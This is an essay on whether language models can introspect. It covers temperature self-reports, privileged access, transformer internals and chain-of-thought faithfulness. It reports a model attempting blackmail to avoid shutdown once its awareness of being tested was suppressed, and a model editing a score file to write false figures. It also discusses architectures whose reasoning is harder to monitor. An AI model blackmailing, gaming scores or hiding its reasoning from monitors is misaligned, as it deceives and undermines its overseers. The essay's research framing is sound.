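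The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can't detect the setting directly. But if the software draws an odd word, the next forward pass can respond to it. So when the model writes its report, its activations can carry information about the temperature only through the tokens the software drew.

A simple example shows how much a reader could learn from those tokens. Suppose there are only two candidates for the next word, an expected one and a surprising one, and the expected word's score is two points higher. The software picks the surprising word about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 21% of the time at 1.5. The surprising word is therefore nearly twelve times as likely at the high setting as at the low one, while the expected word is only about 1.2 times as likely at the low setting as at the high one. So one or two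 surprising words are strong evidence that the temperature is high, but a reader needs quite a few expected words to be confident that it is low.

This may be why the model did better when it had more text to judge. Gemini had answered Comșa and Shanahan's question correctly at a temperature of 0.5, but at 1.5 it answered the same question with a garbled paragraph denying that it had such a setting. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, consider what the sentence suggested about its temperature, and finish with the word HIGH or LOW. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love, pointed to the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

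Comșa and Shanahan make clear that these examples illustrate a concept. They don't measure the model's accuracy, and the model sometimes answered wrongly. It could also look sensitive to temperature without judging anything, because the software samples the verdict at the same temperature as the sentence. If the model always gave LOW a score two points higher than HIGH, regardless of what it had written, it would still answer HIGH about 2% of the time at the low temperature and 21% at the high one. To show that the model uses the text, one would have to vary the temperature of the sentence while keeping that of the verdict fixed.

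Still, if the model does use the text, the same method could be useful for more than temperature. It could, for example, answer a question several times, check how far its answers agree, and report how uncertain it is. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that it could do this out of the user's sight, although whether a hidden monologue counts as inside the model is a separate question.

### Could the report be about someone else?

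Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the model could do the same with another system's text. She asks us to imagine someone who writes a paragraph about elephants, then rereads it to judge whether she was anxious or confident when she wrote it. Because the paragraph is muddled, the writer concludes that she was probably anxious. She may well be right, but she would have drawn the same conclusion about a stranger's paragraph, so she is analysing a text rather than introspecting.

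The objection relies on the philosophical idea of *immunity to error through misidentification*. A person can be wrong about whether she is hungry, but if she feels hungry in the usual way, it makes no sense for her to think that someone is hungry and wonder whether it is her. Zakharova thinks that genuine introspection always has this immunity, because the information it uses can only be about oneself. A model's judgment of its temperature from a transcript lacks this immunity, because the text may show that some system was running at a high temperature without showing that it was this model.

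Comșa and Shanahan partly anticipated the problem. They note that any model given another model's conversation would carry on as if it had written the earlier replies, so they had Gemini write the sentence and judge it within a single response. This makes a mix-up less likely, but somebody could still stop the response halfway and have a different model finish it.

I think the best reply is that a model can gain self-knowledge from its own text even though it could mistake someone else's text for its own. If someone swapped the text, the report would lose the right causal connection to the model's own temperature, so it wouldn't meet the lightweight definition even if it happened to be true. The connection is intact as long as no swap takes place. Similarly, people in choice blindness studies can be fooled about which face they chose, but we don't conclude that people never know which face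 they chose.

This reply makes a better case for calling the result self-knowledge than for calling it introspection. Suppose a neuroscientist concludes from a scan of her own brain that she is anxious. Her report is accurate, and her anxiety caused it by way of the scan, so Comșa and Shanahan's definition, applied to people, would seem to count this as introspection. Even Kammerer and Frankish, whose definition is also very permissive, say that a scientist who applies a theory to her own behavioural data or brain images is not introspecting. Zakharova uses this against the temperature case, and it is hard to see how the lightweight definition could exclude inference from the scan but include inference from the transcript.

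Another possible reply is that the model has an advantage even though the text is public, because whether a word is surprising depends on who was expected to write it. A model reading its own sentence can in principle compare each word with the scores it would have given the alternatives, which are the same scores the temperature acted on. When it reads another model's sentence, its own scores are only a rough guide to the other model's. Someone who has the transcript but can't run the model has even less to go on, though a second copy of the same model would do just as well as the original.

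If models use this, they should judge sampling temperature better from their own text than from another model's. Zakharova proposes such a comparison, and Song and colleagues have since retested the temperature case in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*.

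## The view that introspection must beat what an outside observer can do

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald hold that a model introspects only if it can find out about its own states more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort. By this standard, a model that does no better with its own text than with someone else's isn't introspecting, even if it describes its own state correctly. The standard doesn't mention a private route, although that is the most obvious way to meet it. Nisbett and Wilson set a similar standard for people's reports in 1977.

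### Better than anyone else at the same cost

Under the full definition, introspection in AI is any process that yields information about the AI's internal states and is "more reliable than any process with equal or lower computational cost" that is "available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation". Suppose the model uses a process S, which gives the right answer with probability r(S) and requires computation c(S). Then S is introspection if r(S) > r(O) for every process O that such a third party could use with c(O) ≤ c(S).

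On this view, if a model reports something about itself correctly 80% of the time, and the best an outsider can do with the same computation is 70%, the model is introspecting. This holds even if an outsider could reach 95% by running the model a thousand times, because that takes more computation. But the model has to beat every method that uses no more computation than it does, so a single such method that does as well is enough to show that it isn't introspecting. An experimenter who finds that the model beats one or two methods can't be sure that no better one exists.

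The phrase about special knowledge presumably excludes people such as a user who set the temperature and so already knows it. Song and colleagues add that introspection need not be perfectly reliable, and that "cost" means the amount of computation, so slow hardware makes no difference. They would also be willing to exclude very low-level states, since a model with a shortcut to the value of one artificial neuron doesn't intuitively seem to be introspecting.

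They motivate the definition with an example about a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him, shows him the thermometer and asks whether he has a fever. He reads it and correctly says yes. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused his answer, so the answer seems to meet Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, even though he only read a thermometer. His answer doesn't count as introspection under the comparative definition, because the experimenter can read the same thermometer with the same effort and be right just as often.

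Comșa and Shanahan have a partial reply, because they say that an introspective report should rest on the system's internal activity at the time of the report, and the sleeper's reading is a few minutes old. But this reply fails if the thermometer is still under his tongue. They could also point out that the experimenter handed him the reading, whereas Gemini wrote its sentence about elephants itself. That doesn't help against the comparative definition, because an outsider can read the sentence too.

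The case against the lightweight definition is also practical. People who want to know whether a model is honest or overconfident can already have a second model read its answers. If the first model's self-reports only repeat what the second could work out from those answers, they add no information. For the same reason, Song and colleagues don't think it helps if the model writes its sample sentence out of the user's sight, since anyone else could prompt the model for a sentence and judge that.

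Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, makes a similar case for training models to explain themselves. Suppose a medical model diagnoses acid reflux, and it tends to agree with whatever diagnosis the user suggests. A useful self-report would include the fact that the user's suggestion influenced the diagnosis. On Li's definition, the model has privileged access only if its explanations are better than those of another model with the same resources for training and answering. Li sees this advantage as the practical justification for introspection, since introspection could then reveal failures that would be hard to detect from outside with the same resources.

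A self-report can be useful even when an outsider could match it. Li also argues that a patient's doctor can ask the model follow-up questions in the conversation she is already having, without learning a separate tool. Somebody also has to run the outside evaluator, whereas the jailbroken model could stop itself. These advantages are only a matter of convenience, though, and a self-report can have them without providing any new information.

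The comparative definition also has a practical advantage. It requires only that an outside observer need more resources to match the model, so investigators can check a sample of the model's reports by slower methods and rely on the rest. If only the model could ever know its state, nobody could tell whether its reports were true.

### The temperature test, repeated

Song and colleagues tested their view on the case Comșa and Shanahan had used. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so in June 2025 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to write a sentence and then judge from it whether its own temperature setting was high or low. The sentence had to be about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), and the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. They ran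 each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, giving 567 responses per model.

The wording of the prompt largely determined the answer. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The animal mattered less, but three models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models apparently based their answers on how creative the sentence was. A more careful reader would have allowed for the instruction by asking whether the sentence was odd even for one that was meant to be crazy.

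The second study compared three ways of judging. In self-reflection, a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature, as before. In within-model prediction, the researchers showed a model a sentence that the same model had written earlier, described the prompt behind it, and asked about the temperature of the model that wrote it. Across-model prediction was the same except that a different model had written the sentence. The study used only sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. Neither self-reflection nor within-model prediction was more accurate than across-model prediction.

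However, the accuracies were also no better than chance. The results of the first study largely explain this. Half of the temperatures in the second study were low and half were high, so a model that always answers HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one will be right about half the time on both. Those sentences make up two thirds of the total, so even a model that judged 80% of the neutral sentences correctly would score only about 60% overall. The test therefore had little power to reveal an advantage.

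If two students guess every answer in an exam and get equal marks, the marks don't show that they know the same things. The forum post *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's control group* (2026), which its author wrote with an AI system, argues that in comparisons with observers generally, a tie between two good judges means something different from a tie between two bad ones. The accuracies in the temperature result were at chance, so they don't support Aoki and colleagues' claim that the result shows an outside model can infer the setting from the text.

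The studies also don't provide a clean example of a report that is introspective on the lightweight definition but not on the comparative one, so the thermometer example separates the two definitions better than the data do. The lightweight definition requires accuracy, and these reports were not reliably accurate. An experiment that separated the definitions would need a model that judges its own sampling temperature well and an outsider that judges it equally well.

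Temperature is also a poor test for an advantage, because the activations hold no information about the setting beyond what the sampled words reveal. A model could have done better by checking those words against its own scores, but the lack of any within-model advantage suggests that these models didn't do this, at least with one sentence and such distracting prompts. The result is little evidence about states that are in the activations. Song and colleagues leave open that larger or better models might introspect, and *Me, Myself, and π* reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do.

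### Looking at the world to learn one's beliefs

In 1982, Gareth Evans gave an influential reason to doubt that someone who knows her own mind better than others do must have looked inside it. In a passage quoted in the review essay *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), he points out that to say whether you think there will be a third world war, you have to consider the same things you would to say whether there *will* be one. You think about armies and alliances, not about yourself. Shoemaker's George did the same when he looked out of the window to answer a question about his beliefs. Philosophers call this a *transparency* account, because one "looks through" the belief to what it is about.

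Byrne (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, treats the procedure as an inference from "there will be a third world war" to "I believe that there will be a third world war". Byrne holds that nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. The conclusion is therefore true whenever someone makes this inference, even though the inference looks terrible because many things are true that a given person has never thought about. The conclusion is true even if the premise is false, since a woman who wrongly believes there will be a war is still right that she believes it.

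Her colleague can't use the method on her. If he reasons from "there will be a war" to "she believes that there will be a war", he will be right only when they happen to agree. Her method is therefore exclusive to her and more reliable than his, and it requires no inner scanner. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) calls transparency accounts some of the more promising explanations of both features. According to *Premium economy*, even opponents of these accounts often see it as a major advantage that they need no special mechanism for detecting mental states.

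*Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* disputes this explanation. It argues that transparent methods don't explain our privileged access to our beliefs, and that Evans's version of the claim is too strong. One difficulty is that thinking about the war may lead a person to make up her mind on the spot, so she learns what she believes now, which may not be what she believed before anyone asked. The method also fails for beliefs that won't come to mind, like Pam's about her officemate's name. Still, it works for many ordinary beliefs, which is enough to show that an advantage over other people needn't come from inner observation.

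A language model could use the same procedure. If a user asks whether it believes that a certain village has a railway station, it can answer as if asked whether the station exists and put "I believe" in front. An outsider who has only the user's question would have to guess, but one who can also prompt the model can ask it about the station and attribute the answer to it as a belief. This takes no more work than asking what it believes, so the model lacks the advantage that the comparative definition requires.

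The same disagreement arises over *self-simulation*, in which a model works out internally what it would say in some situation and reports a feature of that answer. Li thinks this doesn't give a model privileged access, because a second model could run the first one and observe the same thing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think it does, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. They disagree about whether the outsider can run the model or has only the prompt, not about what happens in the model.

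### Would a cheap probe end a model's introspection?

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. Aoki and colleagues, for example, used probes that estimate whether a sentence's representation inside the model is positive or negative. Such a probe multiplies a few thousand numbers by a few thousand weights and adds up the results, while a model with eight billion parameters performs billions of multiplications for every token. Even an outsider who has to run the model to get its activations can stop at the layer he wants to read, so he uses less computation than the model uses to produce the first word of its report.

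Taken literally, the definition implies that a model would stop introspecting on a state once someone built a sufficiently accurate probe for it. Song and colleagues say that a model would be introspecting if an outsider needed a "computationally intensive probe" to learn the same thing. So they apparently allow the outsider to examine the model's internals, and the model counts as introspecting only because the probe takes so much computation. Suppose a model reports its uncertainty correctly 70% of the time, and a researcher then publishes a probe that takes little computation and is right 90% of the time. Under this definition, the model would stop introspecting when the probe was published, although nothing in the model had changed.

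By this standard, a man who wakes up feeling feverish introspects his fever only until somebody puts a good thermometer on the bedside table. If Byrne is right that a person's friends may judge her moods better than she does, then she introspects her anxiety only when her friends are unperceptive. Song and colleagues say that they don't mean to capture every intuition about extreme cases, and they propose the definition only for AI. The consequence is correct for their practical purpose, because people should use the probe once it is available. But whether a model is the best available source on itself depends on what other sources exist, so it isn't a capacity that researchers could find by studying the model alone.

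The clause also means that if a model writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before its report, an outsider may use the same amount of computation. Oddly, a model could then become more accurate by reasoning for longer and yet no longer count as introspecting, if the outsider gains more from the extra computation than the model does.

Whether training counts towards the resources an observer uses also matters. In one earlier study, researchers gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to measure how strongly the model held each answer, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the groups from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the numbers that the model assigns to two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer has processed them. The classifier never saw the rest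 of the prompt, yet it scored higher than the model in all four comparisons, for instance 57% against 48% on one measure for Gemma 3-27B. But it could learn from up to 450 examples, so if examples count as resources, it had more to work with than the model did.

Li's version does count training, which seems fairer, but it can't count all of it. A large model's original training took an enormous amount of computation, and an outsider with that much computation could build almost any probe. Li must mean the additional training that teaches a model to explain itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a test along these lines for models that have had such training, which is to train a different model to predict the first one's responses and measure how accurate it is.

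A more serious problem is that an outsider with the model's weights and activations could run the same computation that leads from the model's state to its report, with the same amount of compute and the same result. The outsider could even ask the model and repeat its answer. If such an outsider counts as a third party, no model can ever do better, so the comparative view needs to limit the third party's access as well as their compute. The proposals differ on both limits.

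| Proposal | What the outsider may use | Limit on resources |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Anything that needs no "special knowledge of the situation", including prompts to the model | No more computation than the model uses |
| Li | The model's inputs and outputs, and simulations of the model | Equal resources for training and answering |
| Aoki and colleagues | The model's input and output text | None stated |
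| Singh and colleagues | The model's input | None stated |

Under the last two proposals, the outsider has only text, so a probe that reads activations is irrelevant, however few resources it needs. The classifier that Singh and colleagues trained does beat the model under their proposal, since it used only words from the input. Restricting the outsider to text seems better for testing whether a model's self-report draws on something inside it. The clause about the resources each method needs is better suited to deciding whether to ask the model or use another method.

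Lederman and Mahowald seem to rely on such a limit themselves. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they say Lindsey's concept-injection experiment demonstrates privileged access. Yet Lindsey's best models detected and named the planted concept only about a fifth of the time, and a probe that used little compute to look for the planted patterns would probably do much better. The experiment fits their definition only if knowing which patterns to look for counts as special knowledge.

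Even a real advantage over a fairly chosen outside observer may be weak evidence of introspection. Researchers have trained models to describe their own activations, and found that models explain their own workings better than other models can. Singh and colleagues attribute this to architecture, since a model already processes information in the same form as its own activations, while another model first has to learn to translate them. Li cites the same fact as a reason to expect self-explanation to be more efficient and to work for many kinds of question. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that not having to learn a translation is different from having a separate ability to examine oneself. For introspection, they also require that the model represent its own states as states.

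## Where a language model's inside ends and its output begins

An observer with the full transcript has everything a language model has written, so the model can have more information about itself than the observer does only if it uses something it did not write down. Whether it can do this depends on how much of its earlier activity is still available when it produces a later token. In a transformer, some of that activity is still available, so the common view that the model starts afresh with every token and has only the text to go on is mostly wrong, though it is partly true of the highest layers.

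### How information moves through a transformer

Each layer of a transformer begins with *attention*, which compares the current token's list of numbers with those of earlier tokens and copies in information from the ones that match best. The layer then transforms the result without using any other token's list. Because attention reads the lists as they entered the layer, layer 3 at the current token can read what layer 2 produced for any earlier token, but not what layer 3 produced for that token.

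To avoid recomputing all the earlier lists for every new token, the software stores what attention needs from them. These stored results are the model's *cached activations*. Recomputing them from the text would normally give the same values, since later tokens never change the activations at earlier ones. But if a researcher alters the activations at one token and then stops intervening, the cache preserves the alteration, which recomputing from the text would erase. Experiments on whether models notice a planted concept can use this.

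Suppose a model has three layers, the user's whole prompt is the token "Speak", and the model answers "I picture oranges". It writes "I" after processing "Speak", "picture" after processing "I", and "oranges" after processing "picture". Suppose also that the concept of an orange first formed inside the model while it processed "Speak". The layer in which the concept formed determines whether the model can still use it two words later.

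| Layer in which the concept formed at "Speak" | Layers that can read it at "I" and "picture" |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layers 2 and 3 |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| Layer 3 | None |

If the concept formed in layer 1, it can reach layer 3 at "picture" by three paths, because layer 2 can process it at "Speak", "I" or "picture" before layer 3 reads the result. None of these paths depends on the words "I" and "picture", which contain no information about fruit.

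If the concept formed in layer 3, it can only affect the scores for the next word. If the software then draws "I", as it would have done without the concept, no trace of the concept reaches the next forward pass. If it draws "Orange" instead, the concept re-enters at the bottom of the stack, where all three layers can use it, but the user can now read it too. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out more generally that in a transformer only the written tokens can carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, far less than the list of thousands of numbers it replaces.

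### What a private route can carry

A private route can therefore extend over any number of tokens, and so over more than one forward pass, as long as the information keeps moving up the stack. The orange, for example, formed in the first pass and determined a word in the third.

A model may also describe one of its late-layer states correctly without having read it. In the example, layer 3 at "I" can use the same layer-2 results that layer 3 at "Speak" used, so it may compute the same result again. The later report would then be accurate but not grounded in the state it seems to describe. If a researcher changed only the result at "Speak", and the change didn't affect the sampled word, the report would stay the same.

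A private route is limited mainly by the number of steps it can take one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the longest such sequence between readable tokens the *opaque serial depth*. The count restarts when the model writes a token and reads it back. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's openly available models, they calculate that the depth is at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm comes from attention, which has to add up contributions from all T tokens. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on takes log₂ T rounds. Doubling the length of a conversation therefore gives the model more stored material to draw on, but adds only 20 steps to a limit of more than 11,000.

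A model can do a good deal of thinking within this limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's current flagship model without letting it write out any reasoning. It estimates that Astra completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The post also gives a wider range, from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra got nearly everything in the test suite right.

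Designers can also remove the limit. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds the final list for each token back in at the bottom of the stack when it processes the next one. The sampled word only acts as a gate that scales this list. An orange that formed in layer 3 at "Speak" would then be available to layer 1 at "I", and a reader could not tell from the word "I". *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) has a similar effect because each part of the stack can read from higher parts at the previous token. These designs allow the private chain to grow with every word.

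This became a public issue in September 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a press report that Astra had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, gives the technique's reported name as recurrent depth, which usually means running the same layers several times before producing a word. By itself, this makes the stack of layers taller without returning information to the bottom. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, report that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's private chains of computation are at most about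 twice as long as those of a model from 2023.

### Is a hidden chain of thought inside the model?

Many models now write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and the companies that run them often hide it from the user. The model samples this reasoning like everything else it writes, so a report that depends on reading it does not involve private access. But it is also natural to think of hidden reasoning as something going on in the model's mind.

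Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" to mean, broadly, hidden from the user, and they compare hidden reasoning to the inner monologue that people describe when they reflect on their own feelings and goals. Gemini could have written its sentence about elephants and judged its temperature in hidden reasoning, and the user would have seen only the verdict. Comșa and Shanahan also regard everything the model writes in one turn as a single operation by a single entity, the conversational agent.

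Whether text is internal can't depend on whether it is hidden from the user, because a company could reveal the reasoning by changing its website without changing the model. The argument from unity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who can see the text, but it therefore applies equally to visible text. If the model writes three pages in one turn, everything before the last word would count as internal, even though the user had been reading along.

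Comșa and Shanahan admit that the line between internal and external is blurred even for people. They cite *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas Inga, another museum-goer, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

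A chain of thought seems to be a better candidate than Otto's notebook for part of a mind, because the model automatically processes what it has written and its next step depends on that text. But anyone who reads the notebook can find out where Otto thinks the museum is, so if the notebook is part of his mind, that part is open to other people. So we can grant that written reasoning is part of a model's thinking and still deny that the model has private access to it. A developer or another model can read the hidden text and see that the model considered the answer 12 and rejected it.

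This also limits how far Carruthers's account of inner speech applies to chains of thought. A chain of thought functions like inner speech for the model, but others could read it, just as they could overhear someone talking aloud.

The reply that any reader could draw the same conclusion assumes that the reader understands the words as the model does, which may not always be true. Sheffield and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to encode its activations as ordinary words, so that it only appeared to reason in natural language. They therefore count tokens as readable only if the model learned their meanings from human-made material and its developers haven't turned them into a different kind of data. They accept that ordinary training can make a chain of thought illegible in practice, but they still count such tokens as readable because they want a measure of the architecture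 that developers can apply before training. A model that reasoned in a code only it understood would have an advantage over other readers without having a private route.

### Must introspection happen in silence?

In an online discussion of how to define introspection for language models, one researcher proposed that a model must be able to introspect without producing output, which the researcher took to mean within a single forward pass. Once a model has read its own tokens, it is hard to tell whether the model knows its state directly or has inferred it from the text.

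A commenter objected that this difficulty affects how well people can measure introspection, not what introspection is. Very little thinking fits into one forward pass, and people face no such limit when they introspect. The commenter also mentioned experiments in which models compute over many tokens without using the tokens' content, for example while writing a row of dots.

The dots are a good counterexample to a rule that private introspection must involve no output. They are sampled tokens, but a row of dots has no content, so any useful information must travel through the cached activations. A self-report after the dots could use that information and still meet Lindsey's internality criterion, which rules out only influence through the sampled tokens. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps, because the number of layers stays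 the same.

The researcher conceded that the definition had turned a technical difficulty into a requirement, but offered a hypothetical case in the definition's favor. A woman is asked whether she knows where a dish is. She says that it's in the cupboard, hears herself say so, and concludes that she must know. This doesn't seem like introspection, and her listener learns what she knows at the same moment as she does. Defenders of Evans might reply that everyone silently answers such a question about their own mind by thinking about the dish, and that she has only done so aloud.

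The researcher eventually leaned towards dropping the ban, and suggested testing whether a second model could predict the first one's answer from its written thinking. If it could, the first model would be like the woman with the dish. A failed prediction might mean that the first model was using something that isn't in the text, or just that the second model was bad at interpreting it.

The commenter's objection refutes the ban on output, but it doesn't show that reading one's own output is introspection. Someone could accept everything the commenter says about dots and still insist that introspection requires information that doesn't go through the words.

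### Does written reasoning reflect the computation behind it?

A model that reads its own chain of thought can learn what it wrote, but it can learn what computation produced the text only if the text is a reasonably faithful record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a structural reason to expect some connection. They argue that if a problem needs more sequential steps than a transformer's layers allow, the transformer has to put some intermediate results into its text. This applies only to problems that are hard enough, and it shows that the text contains something the model needs to solve the problem, not that the text is a complete or honest explanation.

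Researchers at Anthropic have compared what models write with what goes on inside them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which finds words that a model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it is about to say them. The lens estimates how a slight change to the activations in layer ℓ at token t would change the final layer at that token and later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

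J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

J_ℓ then converts the activations in any text into scores for words. The averaging matters because an activation can lead to a particular word for reasons specific to one sentence.

The lens often shows steps that a model takes without writing them down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers but not in the text. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in turn, at successively higher layers.

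A model can do several steps of reasoning silently, so it may not need the steps it writes down for an easy problem. Writing does seem to matter for somewhat harder problems. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on school-level maths problems while suppressing the ten strongest J-lens components at each token. This hurt performance much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. They infer that the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations, so the text here is part of the computation.

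Written reasoning can also reflect a state that influences what the model does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the components for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because removing a disposition to say "fake" might simply stop the model from saying it. But the increase in blackmail attempts suggests that the recognition it had been writing down also influenced what it did.

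In other cases the text left out something important. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, it edited the file containing the score. As it wrote the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation", though nothing in the nearby text openly suggested it. Gurnee and colleagues chose such cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often written reasoning is unfaithful. But the cases do show that a model that knew itself only by rereading its text could miss some of its own assessments.

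### Words a model could say but has not

The unspoken words that the lens detects are better candidates for private self-knowledge than a hidden chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers, which a reader could not have known from the copied sentence.

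These representations also seem to determine what a model reports. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of a model's activations made up of a few J-lens components at a time. It accounts for only about 6 or 7% of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it, and meanwhile they replaced its representation of one item with that of another. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

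The J-space is also well placed for a private route. It seems to hold meaningful content from a little over a third of the way up the stack until shortly before the top, where the next word replaces it, so later tokens can still read most of it from the layers above. Gurnee and colleagues found a small group of attention components that pass J-space content from one token to later ones. They planted concepts while the model was reading the user's message, and the model named them in its reply in 54% of trials. Switching off those components cut the rate to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen ones did not reduce it. So models use the path through the cache in practice, although this doesn't settle whether naming a planted concept amounts to knowing one's own state.

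However, the internal states a model can report do not always drive its behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text whose lines all have roughly the same length, and break its own lines at about the right place. While it does this, no numbers appear in the J-space. When asked how long a line is, it loads a number there and correctly answers 46. If the researchers change the numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties, the model answers 65, but the same change has no effect on where it breaks its lines. The report therefore depends on a real internal state, but the model seems to form that state to answer the question, and uses something else to break the lines.

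This is a problem for anyone who asks a model why it did something. The answer might come by a private route from a state that formed only because of the question, and still be wrong about what caused the behaviour. So a private route may not protect against the mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

The lens may be less reliable than these examples suggest. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens seemed to succeed in 7 of 11 layers of this small, old model by one measure, but only nine different words ever ranked first, all of them filler. *J-Space*, however, reproduced a small example on another open model. The GPT-2 result is a good reason not to trust a list of words just because it looks meaningful. The swaps in the Claude models are harder to dismiss because they changed the answers in ways the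 researchers had predicted.

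## How an outsider could check that a self-report took a private route

Suppose a language model says it is thinking about the sea, although nothing in the conversation concerns the sea. To check this, a researcher has to find out what is going on inside the model without relying on the report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests self-reports by making known changes inside a model, points out that without known changes to compare reports against, a true report gets the same score as one that merely sounds true. But if the researcher can discover the state herself, it is hard to see how the state was private, so it seems that nobody can ever check a private report.

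The puzzle of how an outsider could check a private self-report depends on using "private" in two senses. A man in a hospital bed can feel his heart racing while a nurse reads his pulse from a monitor. She can check what he says against the monitor, but he still knows about his heart by a private route because he doesn't look at it. She would be unable to check his report only if his state were private in principle, meaning that no one else could know it with any instrument. Wittgenstein argued that privacy in principle causes a deeper problem, because people could not even talk about such a state.

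### The beetle and the diary

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Sec. 293, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box whose contents they call a "beetle". No one can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might all contain different things, and some might be empty. If these people still have a use for the word "beetle", it can't be to name the thing in the box, because their conversations would go the same way whatever was in there. Wittgenstein thinks the same would be true of "pain" if it were the name of an object that only its owner could inspect.

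Wittgenstein's best-known argument on the subject concerns a diary. Someone has a sensation and decides to call it "S" and write "S" in her calendar whenever it comes back. She can't define "S" in ordinary words, because other people could then understand it, so she concentrates on the sensation as she writes the letter. A week later she has a sensation that seems to be S again. If she had used a piece of card to name a colour, an example from *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* (Law, 2025), she could take the card out of a drawer and compare. With S, she has only her impression that the sensation is the same. Wittgenstein says that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which for him means that "right" has no application and "S" has no meaning.

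According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is with how the diarist tries to name a sensation. Concentrating on the sensation while writing a letter doesn't settle what would count as using that letter in the same way later, so the diarist has nothing definite to remember or forget. Wittgenstein compares relying on such a memory to buying several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that its reports are true. On this reading, the argument doesn't depend on the diarist having a bad memory, since people also misremember public things and can still talk about them. The argument also doesn't apply to secret codes, such as the one Samuel Pepys used in parts of his diary, which other people eventually worked out.

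Law replies that a person can follow a rule without being able to check that he is following it. He imagines a prisoner in solitary confinement who puts an exclamation mark in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks the prisoner wonders whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one. He has no key to the diary and nobody to ask. But if he has been using the mark reliably, he seems to have been following a rule all along. Law concludes that a person who uses a sign must use it reliably but doesn't need a way to check that he does.

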